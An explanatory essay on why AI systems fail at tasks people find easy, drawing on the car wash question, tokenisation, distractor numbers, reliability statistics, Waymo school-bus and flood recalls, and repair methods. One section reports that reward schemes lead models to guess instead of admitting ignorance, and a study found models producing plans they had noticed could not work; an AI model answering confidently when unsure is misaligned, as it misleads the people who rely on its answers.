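Suppose a company wants to identify dishonest job applicants from photographs, that 10% of applicants are dishonest, and that faces carry no information about honesty. The most accurate model then labels everybody honest. Its 90% accuracy might look good, but it never identifies a dishonest applicant, and more photographs won't improve it. A model might do better than 90% on one company's files if, say, the photographs of dishonest applicants came from a different camera, but only because it had learned to tell the cameras apart.

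It can be hard to prove that a task is impossible. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, and so may need supporting evidence that a particular product fails.

### Taking orders at a drive-through

Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, began introducing automated voice ordering at its drive-throughs in 2023 and later expanded it to more than 500 restaurants. In August 2025, the BBC News article *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reported that the company was reconsidering where to use it. Videos of the system's mistakes had attracted millions of views. In one, a man orders a large Mountain Dew, a soft drink, and the system keeps asking what he will drink with it. In another, a customer asks for 18,000 cups of water and seems to crash the system.

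The man with the Mountain Dew placed an ordinary order. The software may ask for a drink with every order, and perhaps it failed to register that he had just named one. The order for 18,000 waters was a prank, but it resembles the cholera case because it consisted of a menu item and a number. A human cashier would have wondered whether the customer was serious, but converting speech into items and quantities doesn't include that judgment.

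Taco Bell said the system had successfully processed two million orders. That figure doesn't give an error rate because it leaves out the unsuccessful orders. If one order in 20 had gone wrong, there would have been about 105,000 bad orders alongside the two million good ones.

Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that people might be better at taking orders when a restaurant is busy. The company would coach its staff on when to use the system and when to step in.

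### Why people expect too much

Someone who hears a machine take a complicated order correctly will probably expect it to handle a simple one. That would be sensible if the machine were a person, because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can choose the right antibiotic for meningitis can be relied on to know that a cholera patient needs fluids.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people infer an AI system's general competence from its performance on one task, as they would with a person. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that he also knows roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but answer neither question. Current models can answer both, but people may still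 make the same mistake with other tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed participants a question that a person or a language model had answered rightly or wrongly, and asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. Participants predicted other people's answers fairly well but did much worse with language models. When mistakes were costly, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to trust it with, because a few impressive answers led people to trust it on related questions, including ones it couldn't answer.

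The participants judged test questions rather than products they used every day, and a regular user may learn where a system fails. The experiment covers both mistaken trust and mistaken distrust. But it supports Brooks's point that people apply to machines a rule that works for people.

### What a stated intended use can do

Makers usually address this problem by stating what the system is for, who should use it and under what conditions. MYCIN had such documentation. When McCarthy asked experts whether the program should be sold to doctors, some said it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected them of a programmer's prejudice that users are idiots, since a physician would presumably know that cholera needs other treatment too. His defence works only if users know enough to notice what the system leaves out, and people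 often turn to such a system because they lack that knowledge.

A stated limit works best when software can check it. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores during a patient's first hour in hospital unless the result of a standard blood count is available. Software can check both conditions and withhold the score. But at Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them before they became ill.

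Other limits are harder to check because they require a judgement about the world. In the hands-off driving example, the same software that can misread a road also checks the limit, so the system can leave its operating domain without detecting it.

The sepsis model shows another weakness of relying on intended use. Michigan used the first version for the purpose Epic had sold it for, predicting sepsis in adult hospital patients, so no sensible statement of intended use would have excluded that hospital. Raji and colleagues similarly call fitness for intended use an incomplete test of whether a product works, because some intended uses are impossible and a vendor's specification may be inadequate for the problem.

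Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, which they say many hospitals don't do with such tools. Some hospitals would find it difficult. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that a model catches to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² = 369

cases, if the true share is about 60%. MetroHealth would collect that many in under three months. A small hospital with 50 cases a year would need more than seven years, by which time its patients, its doctors' habits and the model itself would probably have changed.

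## Why do general-purpose models fail at tasks people find easy?

A hospital can test a sepsis alarm for its one stated purpose. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for almost any task that involves text, and nobody can test them on all of these. Their successes are also a poor guide to where they will fail. By early 2026, leading systems had achieved gold-medal results on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for exceptional school pupils. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that such systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work, and that even a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole task. They call this uneven performance "jagged".

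### A car wash 50 metres away

If you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this question spread on social media in February 2026, after someone showed four chatbots all recommending a walk.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a larger test by Opper, which sells access to many models. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. A polling company asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose "drive".

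Many chatbots have a "thinking" setting, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), the blogger chorrocks tried a version of the question once per setting in consumer products.

| Model | Thinking off, or fast mode | Thinking on | Model decides how much to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 | Walk | Drive | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Walk | Walk | – |
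| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | Drive |
| Grok 4.3 | Drive | Drive | Walk |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Walk | Walk | Walk |
| Kimi K2.6 | Walk | Walk | – |

Newer models don't always do better. Mistral's previous model passed in two of its three modes in March, but its replacement passed in none.

Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another session on Opper's site, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" and GPT-5.5 answered "walk", although GPT-5.5 passed in ChatGPT with thinking on. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so more models may pass now.

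### Text in pieces

Researchers have proposed several causes for lapses on easy tasks, and the causes differ by task. One is how a language model receives text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. It might cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so that the model receives three numbers and no letters. A person can count the r's by looking at the word, but the model has to have learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's.

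In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) asked models to make the same kind of change to letters and to words, such as swapping two letters in a word or two words in a sentence. The models did much better with words. Most could spell words correctly, so they had learned which letters the tokens stood for, but they often failed to use this knowledge when changing the letters in a word.

A model can often avoid the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time before counting, because each letter then usually gets its own token. Tokens can't explain the car wash failure, though, because that question doesn't depend on spelling.

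### Familiar wording

A model may also have learned to respond to the usual wording of a problem. For instance, school arithmetic problems seldom include numbers the solution doesn't need, so using every number is a shortcut that nearly always works.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school math problems into templates and changed the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores somewhat. They then added a sentence that had no effect on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added detail is that five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. The added sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65%, depending on the model.

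Those models are now out of date, but irrelevant numbers still caused errors in 2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests for plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests are padded with costs, distances and times that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models scored lower on requests that contained more numbers.

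Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them and kept the versions that made it fail, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

The text around a question also affects whether a model answers it correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model never answered "drive". Adding details about the user, such as the car's model and where it was parked, raised the score to 30%. An instruction to describe the situation, task, action and result in turn raised it to 85%, presumably because the model then had to state the goal before choosing an answer.

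This remedy was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same four-part instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials when given only that instruction. When the instruction was part of a longer set, like those companies use in real products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

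### What training rewards

A third proposed cause is that training improves some skills much more than others. A language model first learns to predict text, and most of that text comes from Western sources. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, which an Ethiopian would find easy.

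Companies then train the model further by rewarding good answers. This is simplest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, while advice about errands is harder to check automatically. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence for the benefits of reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the benefits extend to other subjects.

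Rewards can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared early models with larger ones that had received more training of this kind. They gave the models sums, anagrams, science questions and other tasks, and estimated how hard people would find each one. The later models got more answers right, but they also gave wrong answers in many cases where an early model would have avoided the question. Errors occurred at every level of difficulty, even the lowest.

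Models have improved a great deal since then, but a weaker form of this result still holds. Li and colleagues tested ten models, several of them from 2026, on everyday choices about which human raters had largely agreed, asking each question seven times. Even the most consistent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was right fewer than six times out of seven on one question in 20.

### Does the model know that the car must be there?

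The car wash failure looks like missing knowledge of the physical world, since a model learns about cars mainly from text and pictures and has never driven one. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how a model's answer changes with distance. They worked with seven models whose parameters are public, which allowed them to read off the probability of each answer and calculate a score:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

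A score above zero means "walk" is a more probable answer than "drive". A score of 2.2, for example, means it is about nine times as probable. At 100 metres, six of the seven models had positive scores on every wording of the car wash question.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, for which walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that fully took account of the need for the car would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had almost the same shape in all seven models, with the car wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount:

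s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) − shift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee score is 6 at 50 metres and 1 at two kilometres, and the shift is 4. The car wash scores are then 2 and −3, so the model recommends walking to the near car wash and driving to the far one. The six failing models switched from walking to driving in this way, at distances between 200 metres and three kilometres. The need for the car influenced their answers, but a short distance could outweigh it. That need should have determined the answer at every distance.

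The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. This suggests that some correct answers are luck. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was one of the five that passed all ten of Opper's runs, but it may favour driving whatever the errand. Asking it whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would test this.

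Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice, because a person can carry a lamp. The table shows how often some of the models chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it wasn't.

| | When necessary | When unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
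| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the first column alone but fourth when both columns count. (The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.) Paired questions also help identify remedies that only appear to work. One added instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on a set of one-sided questions but did not improve its score on the pairs. Jo's experiments used only the one-sided car wash question, so they can't show whether the four-part instruction improved the model's judgement or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

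Wu and colleagues argue that models usually have the knowledge they need, but the form of the request suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had noticed that a plan couldn't work but produced it anyway, and asked about the same facts without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct.

This is good evidence that a model can have a fact and fail to act on it. But the experiment covered only cases where the models had noticed the problem, and so probably had the relevant fact. It is weaker evidence about cases where a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of all requests for Claude Opus 4.7. Those could come from unused or missing knowledge.

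### Once, and every time

GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven of Opper's ten runs. Whether it can answer the question depends on what "can" means. If it is right with probability p each time, independently, then over k attempts

P(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(right every time) = p^k

If a model has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, it has over a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but about a 3% chance of succeeding all ten times. The first figure measures ability, which is enough if somebody can check the answers and keep a good one, but reliability, measured by the second, matters more when nobody checks. Ten right answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a model that fails a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

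METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and uses those times to measure how long a task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. Bengio and colleagues give a 50% horizon of just over two hours for the best systems and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, about a fifth as long. These figures match METR's results for GPT-5.

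METR fits a curve to its results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and a sets how steeply success falls. If h is 130 minutes and success is 80% at 25 minutes, a is about 0.84. The same curve then reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. Extending the curve so far is rough, but it shows why a model that can do an impressive two-hour task may still be unfit for unsupervised work.

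Horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate, as they do in Cyc's chains of default rules. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes them all only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. These figures assume that a single error ruins the task, but an agent can correct errors it notices. If the 99% agent caught and repaired half of its errors, its chance of success would rise from 37% to about 61%. Poor recovery from basic errors, one of the weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues list, therefore greatly reduces the chance of completing long tasks.

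Accumulating errors can't explain the whole gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 130 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons other than their length.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether a model fails consistently or only sometimes. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested coding agents on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, three of its five failures came from the one task it never solved, and it solved at least 18 tasks every time. Its failures were mostly consistent, so rerunning the tasks would have fixed few of them. The test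 is small and covers one kind of programming, but 92% of runs is a high score for work that takes several minutes and many steps.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Gaps between people and models can narrow quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model it tested scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

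The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns its moves. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model has available during a long game. So more than a third of the possible score depended on the software around the model, and a low score alone doesn't show that the model can't work out the rules.

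Once a test is well known, developers also have a reason to work on the skills it measures. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it doesn't guarantee equal progress on tasks people find easy that nobody has turned into a test.

### A lack of understanding, or a shrinking residue?

IBM says that in the public response to the car wash question, sceptics took the failures as proof that AI isn't very intelligent, while others blamed the people who wrote such an unclear question. Researchers and other writers hold more careful versions of both views.

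*The Carwash Test*, which sets out the method behind chorrocks' results, argues that a system that can write a legal brief but can't keep track of a three-sentence problem hasn't demonstrated reasoning, only matched complex patterns in a way that resembles it. The distance curves partly support this, since models stopped recommending a walk only when the car wash was a kilometre away, and a model that understood why the car mattered would probably have recommended driving at any distance. Some right answers also rested on irrelevant reasons. In Opper's first test, Perplexity's Sonar models recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

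But more than a quarter of the people in the poll chose "walk", and nobody concludes that they don't understand cars. They probably answered quickly, and most would have corrected themselves after a moment's thought. Several models likewise pass when they can work through the question first. Haste explains those models' failures better than missing understanding does, but it doesn't explain the failures of Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6, which also failed with thinking on.

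The other view is that these failures seem strange because we judge models by what people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), a preprint from Google, calls jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People easily see that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but they struggle to multiply two 12-digit numbers, which a pocket computer does at once. A model whose abilities developed differently from ours will fail in places that surprise us. If such failures also become rarer with each generation, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, they may mostly disappear.

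This reasonably explains why the failures look strange, but human standards still matter for safety because people decide what to check by guessing what will be difficult. The decline is also uneven, as the results for Mistral and GPT-5.4 show. A lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer errors. If a model's error rate halves but people use it three times as much, it makes 50% more errors.

The two views predict different results on easy questions that are new to every model. If the lapses are a residue, new models should do steadily better on such questions without special training. The car wash question is no longer a very useful test because it has been widely shared online since February 2026. As chorrocks acknowledges, Claude may pass because its designers improved its reasoning or because its training included the answer.

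## Why is such a failure harder to repair than a bug?

A programmer who changes 1.05 to 1.5 in the overtime formula corrects every payslip the typo affected and alters no others. A chatbot's developers can also correct a known mistake, such as the advice to walk to the car wash, but they may not know whether they have removed its cause. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has had similar difficulty with school buses since 2025.

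### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report, and announced it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

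Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused no trouble at school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system sometimes registered a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Engineers found the problem in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took precedence over getting out of its way.

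The formal recall followed in December. American law requires a recall for a safety defect even if every car already has the fix, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains about an earlier case.

The incidents continued after 17 November, when they should have stopped if a bug had been the only cause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo said it had made the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the district had documented 23 since the start of the school year. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which reviews whether a remedy is adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy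 date.

NHTSA's query is not a finding, and the update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The August release reached most cars only in mid-September, so it was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update, and the period after the update was much longer. An example with invented numbers shows how this matters. If there were two violations a week for nine weeks and then one a week for 20 weeks, the update would have halved the rate, yet 20 of the 38 violations would have come after it. A proper comparison would need the number of school buses the cars met in each period, which NHTSA's notice doesn't give.

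Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests a real improvement, though a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for part of that period.

Some incidents may have had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update could hardly have prevented this, because the car waited until the assistant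 gave it wrong information.

The public record also does not show whether a trained model was at fault in the original incidents. Waymo left the form's cause field blank. Software that predicts the movements of other road users usually relies on trained models, but people may have written the instruction to get out of a bus's way. If so, at least part of the failure was an ordinary design mistake. Either way, a feature that had seemed harmless became dangerous when engineers changed another part of the system.

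### One change moves everything

Engineers at Google had described this danger ten years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), where Sculley, Holt and colleagues call it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers change one input to a model, or the selection of training examples, training may alter how the model uses all its other inputs. Improving one model can also make a combination of models worse if a second model has learned to correct the first one's errors.

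The courier model shows why. It had one parameter, w, which training set to 3, and it predicted £60 for a 20 kg parcel although the courier caps its charges at £30. Suppose the shop tries to fix this by adding that bill to three older ones, for parcels of 2, 5 and 8 kg. The value of w with the smallest total squared error is

w = Σ (weight × charge) / Σ weight² = 879 / 493 ≈ 1.78

| Parcel | True charge | Prediction before | Prediction after |
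|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | £6 | £6 | £3.57 |
| 5 kg | £15 | £15 | £8.91 |
| 8 kg | £24 | £24 | £14.26 |
| 20 kg | £30 | £60 | £35.66 |

Retraining reduced the error on the heavy parcel from £30 to less than £6, but it spoiled the three predictions that had been right. The model uses one parameter for all four parcels, so retraining can't change the prediction for the heavy one alone.

A model with a second parameter for the cap would fit all four bills. Large models have room for many such distinctions, so retraining them on new examples usually does far less damage than this. But each parameter still affects the answers to many different inputs, and the developers can't predict which answers a change will disturb. A programmer who edits the overtime formula can at least search the code for everything that uses it.

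### Two hundred fewer errors, three hundred new ones

Suppose a company updates a model, and its accuracy on 10,000 test cases rises from 90% to 92%. The number of errors falls from 1,000 to 800. When the company compares the two versions case by case, it finds that 500 wrong answers have become right and 300 right answers have become wrong:

1,000 − 500 + 300 = 800

Of the 9,000 cases that used to work, one in 30 now fails, and these new errors make up more than a third of all the remaining errors. A customer who relied on the old version for 30 routine jobs would, on average, find one broken. The new errors may also fall mostly on one group of users. For example, a newer speech recogniser may do worse on a particular accent.

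The two accuracy figures don't show how many new errors the update introduced. If accuracy on 10,000 inputs rises from 90% to 92%, the update may have introduced no new errors, or as many as 800 if it corrected all 1,000 old ones. To find out, a company has to keep the old version's answers and compare them one by one with the new version's.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flips" for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They reduce the number of flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right. However, this imitation also limits how much the new model can improve on the old one.

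Ordinary software updates break things too, so programmers rerun old tests to catch this. They can require every test to pass because each has a known correct answer. A developer who applied that standard to a large trained model might never release an update.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if two versions get exactly the same test cases right, they may behave differently in use. Suppose the courier charges by weight alone, but the shop's model also takes account of size, measured in shoeboxes:

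charge = a × weight + b × shoeboxes

By coincidence, every past parcel filled as many shoeboxes as it weighed in kilograms, so any a and b that add up to 3 fit the bills perfectly. If training starts with a at 1 and b at 0, it raises both by equal steps and stops at 2 and 1. If it starts with a at 0 and b at 1, it stops at 1 and 2. Both models make no errors on a held-out test drawn from the same bills. But for a pillow that weighs 1 kg and fills four shoeboxes, the first predicts £6 and the second £9, while the courier charges £3.

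In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same pictures, varying only the random choices made in training, such as the starting values. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on artificially damaged ones, especially pixelated pictures. They found the same pattern in models that look for diabetic eye disease, which performed similarly on the usual test but differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

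Repairs are hard to judge because a team that retrains a model to remove one failure gets another of the many models that fit the data. The new model may lack the known failure and have the same test score, but handle images of pillows, or images from an unfamiliar camera, better or worse than the old one did. The team will notice only if it tests those kinds of image specifically.

### Detecting the water and driving in

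To choose a remedy, engineers need to know whether the system failed to recognise something or recognised it and then did the wrong thing. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

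Training on more pictures of floods might not have helped this car much, since it had already detected the water. It might help if the car had trouble judging the depth. But if the software had been set to slow down rather than stop, engineers would need to change that response. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, would treat that as an insufficiency of specification. Waymo has not said publicly which problem the car had.

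Both kinds of failure occurred in freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and seven on one day in May in which they drove between the cones that closed off a lane near San Francisco. According to Waymo, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The remedy therefore had to improve recognition, change the priorities and make the cars slow down when uncertain. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

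Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes, but had not finished a remedy by 20 November. The June update may have prevented many other incidents, but it did not cover every closed lane.

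### Four remedies

Developers have several ways to respond to such a failure, and they often combine them.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Mistakes on inputs like the new examples | Collection, retraining and possible new errors |
| A hand-written rule | A situation that people can describe exactly | Conflicts with other rules |
| Direct editing of parameters | Single facts in a language model | Side effects that are hard to predict |
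| A narrower operating domain | Failures tied to conditions that staff or software can recognise | Lost service |

When a system fails to recognise something, the usual answer is more data. After its cars had illegally passed school buses, Waymo took two cars to Austin for a four-hour recording session, for which the school district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. "After that, they had another two or three violations," a district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). This doesn't prove the recordings were useless, since Waymo may not have used them yet. But if the cars already recognised the buses and moved off for another reason, recordings of flashing lights would not have helped.

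Confirming that such a repair worked also takes a lot of driving, whereas the payroll programmer can check a fix by recalculating a few payslips. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than one bus in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could collect that many encounters within months, but it would have to start counting again after any update that might affect the result.

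*A hand-written rule*, such as "stay stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm", is clear, can be checked in advance and doesn't change when the model is retrained. But it works only if the software recognises the bus and its signals, and people have to decide what happens when it conflicts with another rule, such as making way for a fire engine. With 50 rules, there are 1,225 pairs that might conflict. A rule may also need information that the car no longer has. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer from view.

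Editing a model's parameters directly comes closest to correcting a line of code. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues found parameters in a language model that were important for recalling particular facts. By changing these parameters slightly, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The same technique could correct a fact that a model had wrong.

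However, facts are connected, so an edit that gives a singer a new sister should also change the model's answer about how many siblings she has. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and found that edited models often failed to make these related changes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that with some methods a single edit could ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. These experiments used models that are now old, and methods have improved since. But editing also requires a definite fact to replace, and it is not clear which fact one would replace to fix a car that drives off too early.

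Narrowing the operating domain is the fastest remedy because it requires no diagnosis. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such restrictions depend on someone predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

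Restricting where or when a system operates means it does less. Without freeways, Waymo trips may take longer and cost more, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the Austin school district wanted Waymo's cars off the roads from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about eight hours of every school day.

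Such a restriction could even make the roads less safe if people made the same journeys with worse drivers. Waymo claims that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a girl who ran out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately. Both comparisons are Waymo's own, but five other vehicles passed the stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still.

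## How have researchers classified AI failures?

The right remedy depends on the kind of failure, so researchers have listed the ways computers, and later AI systems, fail. Someone facing a new failure could look up its type in a good list and see what had helped in similar cases.

The lists use different headings mainly because they sort failures by different criteria. At Kenwood High School, for example, a gun detector raised an alert over a student with a crisp packet. That failure could be classified by what in the software caused it, at what stage of the work the mistake arose, what the failure looked like, what harm it did, or who should have prevented it.

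### From computer risks to AI failures

In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Neumann published a list of ten sources of computer risk, which *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reprints. The list includes mistakes in the requirements, design flaws, program bugs, users' mistakes, deliberate misuse, broken equipment, natural causes and faulty upgrades.

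The worn-out calculator key belongs under broken equipment, and the mistyped overtime formula belongs under program bugs. Waymo's August 2025 software release might count as a faulty upgrade. But the speech recogniser that writes "sheep" for "ship" has no obvious place, because no heading covers a model's training examples. Collecting recordings in only two cities would have to count as a design flaw or a gap in the requirements.

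Scott and Yampolskiy found the list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. They left out hardware and replaced the list with four questions, so each failure gets several codes.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What were the consequences? | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, for individuals, corporations or communities |
| How far did people intend it? | Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious |
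| Could anyone have prevented it? | Easily, with some difficulty, with great difficulty, not at all |
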